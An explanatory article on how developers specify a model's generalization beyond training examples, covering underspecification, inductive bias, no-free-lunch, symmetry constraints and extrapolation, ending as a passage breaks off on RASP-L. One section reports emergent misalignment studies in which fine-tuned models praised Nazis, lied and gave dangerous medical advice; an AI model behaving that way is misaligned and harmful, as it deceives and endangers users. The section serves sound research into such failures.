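# Specifying how a model should generalize by means other than training examples

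## Why do training examples leave open how a model will extrapolate?

To train a model, a developer collects inputs paired with the correct outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match. The developer usually also wants correct outputs on inputs that nobody collected. The examples alone do not determine those outputs, because many rules for mapping inputs to outputs agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere. Developers can convey which rule they intend in other ways, such as changing the model's design, adding terms to the quantity that training minimizes, limiting what the model computes internally, writing instructions, or choosing the order in which training proceeds.

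Suppose an agent meets objects that are either red or blue and either square or circular. During training, every red square earns a reward, every blue circle earns nothing, and no other objects appear. At test, the agent finds a red circle and a blue square. Four rules fit the training data perfectly. The objects that earn a reward could be all red objects, all square objects, all objects that are red or square, or only objects that are both. These rules give the two test objects every possible combination of labels, so any choice at test agrees with some rule that made no training errors. Training on more red squares would not rule out any of the four. The *intended rule*, meaning the input-output behaviour the developer wants on inputs unlike the training examples, could be any of them.

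Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It generally went for the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the maze in a simpler form and trained 100 agents. Most also strongly preferred the gem, though a different random seed could change the preference. When the red test line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line. This is probably because the agent receives the image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid, and one that relies on the green grid will also go to green things. The apparent choice between colour and shape was partly a choice between these grids, which no designer had thought to specify.

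Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar maze with goals in three colours and four shapes. Shape tended to drive the agents' choices more than colour did. The agents' preferences were consistent, even though the training reward had not determined them. In about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two objects an agent would pick more often.

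*Underspecification* means that several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to whole training pipelines. A pipeline is underspecified if many of the functions its model can express have close to the lowest possible error on data from the training distribution. This does harm when those functions behave differently on other data. The usual test, on a randomly held-out part of the data, does not reveal the problem because all of these functions do well on it. D'Amour and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. In every application, they found equally accurate models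 that diverged on harder tests.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which an unintended rule scores best in training. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink improved accuracy on the training distribution, so the best-scoring model had to use it. When the task is underspecified, the intended rule scores as well as any other, but training may still produce a different one. Steering a model towards the intended rule therefore need not reduce its accuracy on familiar inputs.

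Inputs that differ in kind from those used in training are *out of distribution* (OOD). Because language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, the term only makes sense for them relative to a particular dataset. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), for instance, counts a domain as OOD if the dataset from the latest round of training does not represent it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that when a task is underspecified, a model may do well on new data by accident, so good OOD results should be interpreted cautiously.

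### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

When several rules fit the training examples equally well, something else must determine which one the learner chooses. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, called this bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey of the subject quotes his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict agreement with the observed instances. It is now usually called *inductive bias*.

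The red squares illustrate Mitchell's argument that a learner needs a bias. A learner without one keeps all four surviving rules. Two of them reward the red circle and two do not, and they split evenly on the blue square as well. The same is true of larger problems, because for every rule that fits the data, there is another that differs from it only on the unseen input in question. A learner without bias can therefore recall its examples but cannot generalize to new inputs.

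Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this point as a theorem about average error, now known as "no free lunch". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell) make eight kinds of bowl, and a learner knows whether each of six kinds tastes good. Of the 256 ways to label all eight kinds, four agree with those six known labels. Whatever the learner predicts for the remaining two kinds, it is right about both under one of the four labellings, wrong about both under another, and right about only one under the other two. Its average error across the four labellings is therefore one half, the same as for guessing.

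If all possible target functions are equally probable, every learning algorithm has the same expected share of wrong labels on inputs outside the training set. Under this assumption, cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-back data, has no advantage over choosing the method that does worst.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the uniform distribution over problems as a tool of proof, not as a description of the world, so he does not conclude that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming this distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because seen labels then carry no information about unseen ones. They still accept that any procedure going from data alone to conclusions must contain a bias. But they add that many standard algorithms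 also take a second input, a class of candidate rules that somebody chose, and that learning theory can show these algorithms do well relative to that choice. The practical problem for a developer is then how to supply the second input.

### Prior odds and unusual rules

Bayesian probability puts a size on the problem. Let $f$ be the intended rule, $g$ a rival and $S$ the training set. A learner that updates by Bayes' rule ends up with the odds

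$$\frac{P(f\mid S)}{P(g\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid f)}{P(S\mid g)}\times\frac{P(f)}{P(g)}.$$

If both rules predict every training label with certainty, then $P(S\mid f)=P(S\mid g)=1$ and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More examples of this kind don't change the odds, provided the choice of inputs carries no information about the rule. (A learner that suspected its teacher of leaving out blue squares on purpose could infer something from their absence.) A single blue square labeled with its reward would decide between the rules, because that example has probability 1 under "square objects are rewarded" and 0 under "red objects are rewarded". Other ways of specifying how the model should generalize matter when the deciding example is missing, often because nobody foresaw the ambiguity.

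A *channel* is any means of conveying the intended rule to a learner. Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the intended rule $f$ and in favour of a rival $g$, and a message $M$ arrives by some channel other than examples. The message multiplies the odds in favour of $f$ by $P(M\mid f)/P(M\mid g)$. This ratio must exceed 99 for $f to become the more probable rule, so the message must supply more than $\log_2 99\approx 6.6$ bits of evidence. If the prior odds were a million to 1 against $f$, the threshold would be about 20 bits. Reaching the threshold only makes the two rules equally probable. Moving from 99 to 1 against $f$ to 99 to 1 in its favour takes about 13.3 bits.

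These bits measure how strongly a message favors one rule over another, which has little to do with its length. The words "go by shape" could be enough. But if the learner expects such a statement to be false with probability $\varepsilon$, the statement shifts the odds by a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which exceeds 99 only when $\varepsilon$ is below one in a hundred. Overcoming odds of a million to 1 would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about one in a million.

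An *unusual rule* is an intended rule to which the learner's inductive bias gives low weight compared with other rules that fit the same data. Whether a rule is unusual depends on the learner, not on how natural the rule seems to people. "Go to the line, whatever its colour" is a natural instruction to a person, but it was an unusual rule for most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained. It would probably have been less unusual for Brown and Young's agents, which leaned towards shape.

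In small networks, researchers can estimate the prior directly by setting the parameters at random many times and recording which function each setting produces. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* for networks that map seven binary digits to one, which gives 128 possible inputs. If 64 of these are used for training, $2^{64}$ functions fit the training data, and choosing among them uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks' prior instead favors simple functions, with a function's probability falling roughly exponentially with its complexity, across some 38 orders of magnitude. Starting the networks from more widely scattered parameters weakened this preference, and performance on simple targets got significantly worse.

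Neural networks follow the Bayesian account only loosely. They are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps that each lower the error a little, rather than by drawing parameters at random until a set fits. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between ten thousand and a million copies of various networks and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely tracked estimates of the Bayesian posterior, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size. However, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks", and defend weaker versions of it.

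*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) also proves that random drawing and gradient descent can generalize differently. It analyses matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. As the network gets wider, random drawing generalizes worse, until it is no better than chance, in cases where gradient descent is known to generalize well. Random drawing improves with greater depth. No one has measured such odds for a large language model, so the bit counts above are best taken as a guide to scale.

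### Where a developer can act

Training a neural network means choosing its parameters, a long list of numbers $\theta$. From a starting point $\theta_0$, the procedure looks for parameters that make

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda R(\theta)$$

small, where $f_\theta$ belongs to the class $\mathcal{F}$. The sum is the average error on the $n$ training examples. $R$ is a *regularizer*, a term that penalizes some property of the model besides its errors, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function the network's architecture can express. Where many values of $\theta$ do equally well, the result depends on where the search began and which way it went.

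Each of the five channels acts on a different part of this description, and the squares and circles illustrate how. In the table, *representations* are the vectors of numbers a network computes between input and output.

| Channel | Where it acts | A version for "square objects pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The class $\mathcal{F}$ | A fixed first layer averages the three colour grids, so that pure red and pure blue become identical |
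| Penalty | The term $\lambda R$ | The penalty grows when recolouring an object changes the output |
| Constraint on representations | The vectors inside $f_\theta$ | The developer deletes the direction along which red and blue objects differ |
| Instructions and documents | The inputs $x_i$, or $\theta_0$ by way of earlier training | The words "shape decides the reward" accompany each example, or the model reads about the rule beforehand |
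| Order of training | $\theta_0$ and the path from it | Colourless shapes come first and coloured ones later |

Some ways of specifying generalization are hard to separate from training examples. A document describing how a model should behave is itself training text, because the model learns to predict its words and they count toward the training loss like any other data. But it is not an example of the task, which would pair an input with the intended response. For instance, a page explaining that shape determines the reward doesn't present an object or a choice. The recolouring penalty is also a borderline case, since a developer could get much of its effect by adding recoloured objects to the training set.

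### Three grades of verification

Some properties of a model are guaranteed by its construction or by a proof, so nobody has to run the model to check them. For example, if the first layer averages the colour grids, no setting of the parameters can make the network treat a pure red square and a pure blue one differently. But this guarantee covers only that property. The network may still have learned either to measure area or to count corners, and testing it on a square with a notch cut out would show which.

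Other properties can be measured in the trained model. A developer can compute the final value of a penalty, or check how accurately a simple classifier predicts an object's colour from the model's representations. These measurements describe the model only on the inputs used to make them, so applying them to other inputs requires a further argument.

The rest can be seen only by testing the model's behaviour on chosen inputs. D'Amour and colleagues call these evaluations stress tests. One kind compares performance across subgroups, another shifts the whole test set in a known way, such as by adding noise to images, and a third alters a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Showing the agent a red circle beside a blue square is the simplest sort of stress test. Failing a test refutes the claim that a model follows the intended rule, but passing is weaker evidence,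 because many rules fit a finite set of tests, just as many fit a finite set of training examples. There is often no stronger check for written instructions or for the order of training.

### Emergent misalignment

Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. A model already has a strong inductive bias from earlier training when fine-tuning begins, so a narrow dataset can have wide effects.

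The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful or flawed examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security vulnerabilities, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data.

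How often it did so depended on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate was 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. A model trained the same way on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code was not in itself the cause. The original experiment also found no broad misalignment in another control, where users asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

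Others have reproduced the result, but not consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o. However, only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of two training runs, and those 2 each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared versions of four large models trained on secure and insecure code. All four models' alignment scores on the original eight questions fell after insecure-code training. The training data does not have to be code, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* got a stronger effect from wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

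The insecure-code examples illustrate underspecification because they seem to fit at least two rules, a narrow one (write insecure code when someone asks for Python) and a broad one (act against people's interests). Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints suggest that a model can learn the narrow rule without the broad one. In one run of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had picked up 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the eighth of 40 steps and was not yet measurably more misaligned than its secure-code twin. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule of one fine-tuning run, and found no strong case of better broad alignment at an equal or lower training loss. The two results are compatible because a run stopped early has usually not reached its lowest loss. They leave open whether the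 narrow rule fits the data as well as the broad one or only nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted its alignment scores afterwards, as one would expect if a model's prior inclinations largely determine how it generalizes.

The effect is easy to mismeasure. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When an added instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code.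 An intervention that reduces the rate on the original eight questions to zero may therefore have taught the model either the narrow rule or a broad one that applies only when the context resembles code.

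## What does a rule built into the architecture guarantee?

A network whose first layer averages the colour grids cannot express the rule "red objects pay", so it cannot learn that rule, however strongly an ordinary network would have favoured it. In Bayesian terms, the design sets the rule's prior probability to zero. An architecture can therefore help with an unusual rule as much as with a familiar one, provided the developer can name a property that the intended rule has and competing rules lack.

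The best-understood properties of this kind are symmetries. A *group* is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in succession. Rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. A function $f$ is *invariant* if $f(gx)=f(x)$ for every $g$ in the group and every input $x$, where $gx$ is $x$ after the transformation $g$. It is *equivariant* if $f(gx)=g\,f(x)$, so that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. The energy of a molecule is invariant under rotation, while the forces on its atoms are equivariant because they turn with the molecule.

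A developer can make any network $f$ invariant to a finite group $G$ by averaging its output over all transformed copies of the input:

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx).$$

To check this, transform the input by any $h$ in the group:

$$F(hx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(ghx)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g'\in G} f(g'x)=F(x).$$

The middle step holds because $g'=gh$ runs through the whole group as $g$ does, in a different order. The equality doesn't depend on the weights of $f$ or on where $x$ came from, so it holds before and after training, and on inputs unlike any in the training set. All the copies therefore receive the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. Averaging $g^{-1}f(gx)$ instead gives an equivariant network. Either average takes $|G|$ passes through the network for each input.

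### What a correct symmetry is worth

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated how much averaging improves accuracy. They split a predictor $f$ into its group average $\bar f$ and a remainder $f^\perp=f-\bar f$. If the true function is invariant and every transformed input is as probable as the original, the expected squared error of $f$ exceeds that of $\bar f$ by the mean square of $f^\perp$. The cross term vanishes because the remainder averages to zero over the transformed copies of an input, while the true function and $\bar f$ are the same for all of them. Under these assumptions, averaging never increases the expected error, and it reduces it unless $f$ was already invariant.

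They also worked out the expected reduction in squared error for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. With $n$ examples, $d$ input variables and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is $\sigma^2 a/(n-d-1)$ when $n>d+1$, where $a$ is the number of dimensions of linear functions that the symmetry rules out. For example, when $d=10$, $n=31$ and $\sigma^2=1$, a target that is unchanged by any reordering of the ten variables has a symmetry that rules out nine dimensions, which reduces the expected squared error by 0.45. If the target's only symmetry is that it stays the same when one particular variable flips its sign, one dimension is ruled out and the reduction is 0.05.

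A common prediction is that making a neural network invariant to $|G|$ transformations divides the data it needs by about $|G|$. Adly (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* on a task with a known symmetry. The inputs are points in a ring around the origin, and the label is 1 where $\cos(n\theta)>0$ and 0 elsewhere, with $\theta$ the point's angle. This makes $n$ petals separated by $n$ gaps, so turning the pattern by $360/n$ degrees leaves it unchanged. Adly used seven values of $n$ from 1 to 12, added 5% label noise, and compared five families of networks, in which every network had 1,185 parameters.

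| Family | Treatment of each input | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | Averages the output over the $n$ correct rotations, in training and at test | +1.28 |
| Wrong symmetry | Averages over $n$ rotations at 0.7 times the correct spacing | −0.77 |
| Augmented | Trains on all $n$ correct rotations, but uses a single input at test | Undefined |
| Plain | Nothing added | 0 by definition |
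| Regularized | As plain, with a penalty on large weights | −0.04 |

For each family and each $n$, Adly found the smallest training set with which at least three of five random seeds reached 80% accuracy. Petals get narrower as $n$ grows, so every family needed more data for larger $n$. To account for this, the exchange rate compares each family with the plain network. It is the slope of $\log_2(N_{\text{plain}}/N_{\text{family}})$ against $\log_2 n$, where $N$ is the number of examples needed. The theory predicts a rate of 1, which means that doubling $n$ halves the data a family needs relative to the plain network. At $n=12$, the network with built-in symmetry needed 400 examples and the plain network needed 6,400.

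The estimate of 1.28 is much less certain than that comparison suggests. Its 95% interval runs from 0.92 to 2.05, but this ignores variation between seeds. A replication on five new seeds gave an interval that allows for this variation, from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero. In that replication the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples at $n=12$ instead of 400. Raising the accuracy target from 70% to 85% lowered the rate from about 0.96 to 0.14. Adly also tried more closely spaced training-set sizes for three values of $n$ and got an estimate of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71, partly because the largest set was too small for the plain network at $n=8$. Adly calls the whole study exploratory, having chosen this measure after seeing the data and without preregistering the design.

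The control with the wrong symmetry does as much averaging as the correct version, but it mixes points inside petals with points in gaps. (Its $n$ steps don't add up to a full turn, so the proof above does not apply to it.) Its point estimate is worse than having no constraint, though the interval, from −1.93 to 1.48, does not rule out a benefit. The correct version did better than the wrong one by 1.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, which excludes zero. The data savings therefore came from matching the task's symmetry rather than from averaging alone.

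*Data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training inputs, is the obvious alternative to a built-in symmetry. In the main experiment, the augmented network never reached 80% accuracy for any $n$ of 3 or more. But when Adly also averaged its outputs over the rotations at test time, its accuracy matched the built-in version's to the last bit after every pass through the data. The augmented network had already trained on the average of its outputs over the copies, so averaging at test time as well made it the same function with the same training. This equivalence doesn't hold for architectures whose intermediate layers are also equivariant. With simple averaging, though, a developer can add the guarantee to a network that somebody else has already trained.

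### Symmetry in large models

These networks are tiny, and a larger model with more data might learn the symmetry by itself. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how colliding objects move, a task with exact rotation, translation and reflection symmetry. On small datasets, the equivariant transformer did much better than a standard one, but the standard one did as well with augmentation and thousands of passes through the data. When data were plentiful, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model had about half the standard model's error at every compute budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. These budgets count idealized operations, and actual training times for the same count could differ tenfold. The largest language models of the time used about $10^{25}$ operations.

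In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained models on 34 million molecular configurations to predict energies and forces. Error fell as a power of the compute used, and it fell more steeply the more fully the architecture encoded rotation, so the advantage of encoding it grew with compute. This held even when compute was measured in hours of actual processor time. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, the slopes with and without built-in symmetry were statistically compatible, and the advantage was a roughly constant factor. The two studies used different tasks and kinds of network, so it remains unclear whether the benefit grows with scale or only persists.

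The best-known counterexample is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, contains a module that is equivariant to rotation and translation because, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a slightly rotated protein is a completely different object computationally. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It generates structures from raw atomic coordinates, without the reference frames that AlphaFold 2 attached to each amino acid, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*. It learns the symmetry through data augmentation, and several later models of molecules do the same. AlphaFold 3 shows that a model can be excellent without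 the constraint, but it also differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence about the constraint itself than the two controlled comparisons.

Learned symmetry can also extend beyond the training data. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sets of points in space, with a limited number of transformed copies of each set. The models learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale from relatively few copies, and much of this carried over to shifts and scalings larger than any in training. They needed far more copies to learn to ignore distortions that change angles, and still did worse. Even in the successful cases, the symmetry was only approximate and its error had to be measured, which is unnecessary for the averaged network.

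### Continuing a pattern beyond the data

Symmetry concerns transformed copies of an input, but developers often want a model to continue a pattern beyond the range of their data. Architecture also determines what a network does there.

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that compute $\max(0,z)$. These networks compute piecewise linear functions, and beyond the data the last piece continues. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. Along any ray from the origin, the predictions approach a straight line, and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. In their experiments with a range of depths and widths, the predictions were almost perfectly straight just outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics,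 cosines and square roots. They could extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data covered all directions from the origin.

Suppose such a network fits $\sin x$ perfectly between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. The curve is rising with slope 1 at the right-hand edge, so the network's predictions keep rising at that slope. It predicts about 3.1 at $3\pi$ and about 6.3 at $4\pi$, though the sine is 0 at both points. If the data had stopped at $5\pi/2$, at the top of a wave, the network would predict 1 for every larger $x$. More examples inside the interval would only improve the network's estimate of the slope at the edge.

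If a developer knows that the target function repeats every $2\pi$, they can replace the input $x$ with its remainder after division by $2\pi$. The network's output then repeats every $2\pi$ whatever its weights, so a network that has learned one full period is correct for every $x$. This is another case of invariance, here to shifts by whole periods. These shifts form an infinite group, so averaging over them is impossible, but changing the input also guarantees the invariance.

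Shortest paths show how a built-in operation can help without dictating the answer. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source to every point in a network of roads by repeating the update

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\,\big[\,d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\,\big],$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$ and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the road between them. A graph neural network has a similar structure. It updates each point by combining messages from its neighbours, and a small ReLU network computes each message. If the architecture combines the messages by taking their minimum, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers, which is a linear function. If the architecture adds the messages up, as is more usual, the small networks have to imitate the minimum themselves. On graphs like those in training, the choice made much less difference. On graphs with new sizes, shapes and edge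 lengths (larger graphs pose a problem akin to that of longer inputs for a transformer), Xu and colleagues found that the version with the minimum extrapolated well and the version with the sum did not.

A built-in minimum guarantees less than a built-in symmetry. A network averaged over a symmetry group is invariant whatever its weights, but a graph network with a built-in minimum finds shortest paths only if it also learns to add edge lengths, which depends on the training data. In the same experiments, errors rose when the training graphs were all very sparse or all very dense, probably because simpler, wrong rules work well enough on such graphs.

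### Representable and observed

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, state two conditions that cover these cases. The mechanism behind the data must be *representable*, meaning that the architecture can express it exactly and not just approximate it over some range. It must also be *observed*, meaning that the training data determine which expressible function is the right one. A ReLU network can represent $|x|$ exactly, and after training on an interval around zero it continues both arms with almost no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it trains on only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven because it has no information about them.

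Learning a sine wave can fail in either way. A plain ReLU network cannot represent the wave over an unlimited range. A network with a built-in but adjustable period can represent it, but the data may not determine the period. If all the examples lie between 0 and 5, a wave that repeats every 6 can fit them as well as one that repeats every $2\pi$, because neither repeats within that range. At $x=6.5$, the first gives about 0.48 and the second about 0.22.

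Meeting both conditions still doesn't ensure that training finds the right function. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) tested units that compute $x+\sin^2(ax)$, which other researchers had proposed for periodic data. In the simplest test, they trained a single unit on a curve generated by an identical unit with $a=1$, starting with $a$ between 0.7 and 1.3. The unit could represent the curve exactly, but gradient descent reached $a=1$ in only a small minority of runs and got stuck at other nearby values in the rest. Training larger networks tended to raise the frequency and produce units that acted as nearly straight lines joining the data points. The most successful method kept a population of simple networks, each with its own estimate of the period, and generated new estimates from the most accurate ones.

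Rocha and colleagues also note that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant prediction, close to the best single guess for the training data, rather than following a straight line to infinity. They also note that changing the activation function does not necessarily reduce errors outside the training range. A network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, was trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. At $x=200$ it returned about 1,100, where the correct value is 40,000.

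By the same analysis, equivariance guarantees exact behaviour only along the directions in which the group moves an input. Adly's networks were trained on points at distances of 0.1 to 1 from the centre. At a distance of 5, a network with built-in rotations still gives matching answers to all $n$ rotated copies of a point. But rotations never change a point's distance from the centre, so the architecture does nothing to make those answers right.

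### When the constraint is wrong

A network that is invariant to all rotations must give the same output for a 6 and an upside-down 6, which looks like a 9. If the two digits are equally common, the network can classify at most half of them correctly. More labelled digits would not help, because no setting of the parameters separates the two. The architecture gives the intended rule a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every inductive bias carries some risk of this kind, but data can still override a weaker bias.

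With the digits, the developer would see accuracy stall during training. The mistake is harder to catch when nothing in the training data contradicts the constraint. A rotation-invariant classifier of capital letters, trained on a set that contained W but not M, would fit the training data well and then classify most Ms as Ws.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of *symmetry breaking*, the failure of a symmetry to hold. Symmetry breaking is functional when the correct output does not follow the symmetry, so that $f(gx)\neq g\,f(x)$ for some input $x$ and transformation $g$. It is distributional when some versions of an input are more common than others, as with coffee mugs, which people usually photograph upright. The paper counts 6 and 9 as distributional, on the view that they are different digits that look alike when turned.

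They also give a way to measure the distributional kind. The developer randomly rotates half of a dataset and trains a classifier to tell the rotated items from the untouched ones. If orientation carries no information, the classifier can do no better than 50% on new items. If there are four possible rotations and every original is upright, the best possible score is 87.5%, because one rotation in four leaves the item unchanged. Several standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional shapes were far from uniform under rotation. Equivariant models still did better on some of them but not on others, particularly those where an object's orientation helped predict its label.

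Elesedy and Zaidi assumed that transformed inputs are as probable as the originals. Lawrence and colleagues proved that without this assumption, averaging a model over the symmetry can make it less accurate, even when the true labels are perfectly invariant. For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1$, the symmetry flips the sign of a second variable $x_2$, and the two variables are always equal in the data. Ordinary least squares, choosing the smallest weights that fit, gives $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, which is right on every such input. Averaging over the symmetry after training removes the second term and leaves $\tfrac12x_1$, which is half the correct value. Augmentation during training avoids the problem here because $x_2$ no longer helps predict the output, so the fit puts all the weight on $x_1$. A developer can always make a finished model exactly invariant by averaging, but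 its accuracy may fall.

Enforcing even a correct symmetry makes a network less flexible. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) proves that equivariance constraints reduce what a network of a given size can express. *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) shows that the lost functions include some with the right symmetry. A developer can make an attention layer, the main component of a transformer, equivariant in several ways. Each way allows only some of the equivariant functions that the unconstrained layer can represent, so choosing one rules out others.

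### Approximate equivariance

Santos-Escriche and colleagues point out that exact constraints are too restrictive when a symmetry holds only roughly, for instance because of noise or because a computer has divided space into a grid. The usual solution is to relax the constraint, so that the network starts from the symmetry but can depart from it where the data don't fit it. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) is a recent example. Earlier ones include a design by Wang, Walters and Yu for physical systems with imperfect symmetry, and one by Romero and Lohit that learns from data to what extent a symmetry should hold.

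A simple case shows what the relaxation gives up. Let the network compute $F(x)=S(x)+\varepsilon\,r(x)$, where $S$ is exactly invariant, $r$ is unconstrained and training chooses $\varepsilon\ge 0$. Then

$$|F(gx)-F(x)|=\varepsilon\,|r(gx)-r(x)|.$$

If the design keeps $r$ between −1 and 1, the difference is never more than $2\varepsilon$. This bound holds for every input, and although its strength depends on training, the developer can read $\varepsilon$ off the trained model. If $r$ is an ordinary ReLU network with unbounded output, a small $\varepsilon$ guarantees very little. Far from the data, $r(gx)$ and $r(x)$ each change linearly with distance, usually at different rates, so the violation can grow in proportion to the distance. It may be negligible on every test the developer runs but large on the inputs where the developer was relying on the symmetry.

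A relaxed network can learn to tell 6 from 9, given labelled examples of both. The same freedom lets it learn accidental patterns in the training set. Suppose every mug in a set of photographs has its handle on the right and every jug has its handle on the left. A network with exact mirror symmetry cannot use the side of the handle to tell them apart, so it has to find some other difference. A relaxed network can use the side of the handle, and doing so would classify every photograph in the set correctly.

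## Can theory predict when a transformer will handle longer inputs than it was trained on?

The best-understood example of an architecture's inductive bias is how transformers handle inputs longer than any they were trained on. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and keeps a vector for each. In every layer, several *attention heads* give each position a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with larger weights where the vectors match better. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the prediction of the next token. Many transformers also use *positional encodings*, which mark each token's position.

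A transformer can process a sequence of any length with the same weights, so one trained on short strings still gives some answer for long ones. *Length generalization* means that this answer is correct, which the short training strings alone cannot ensure.

### Programs that a transformer can run

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. A RASP program can transform each token separately or combine earlier tokens as an attention head does. It cannot loop, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduced RASP-L, a more restricted version of the language. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot find the midpoint of a string.

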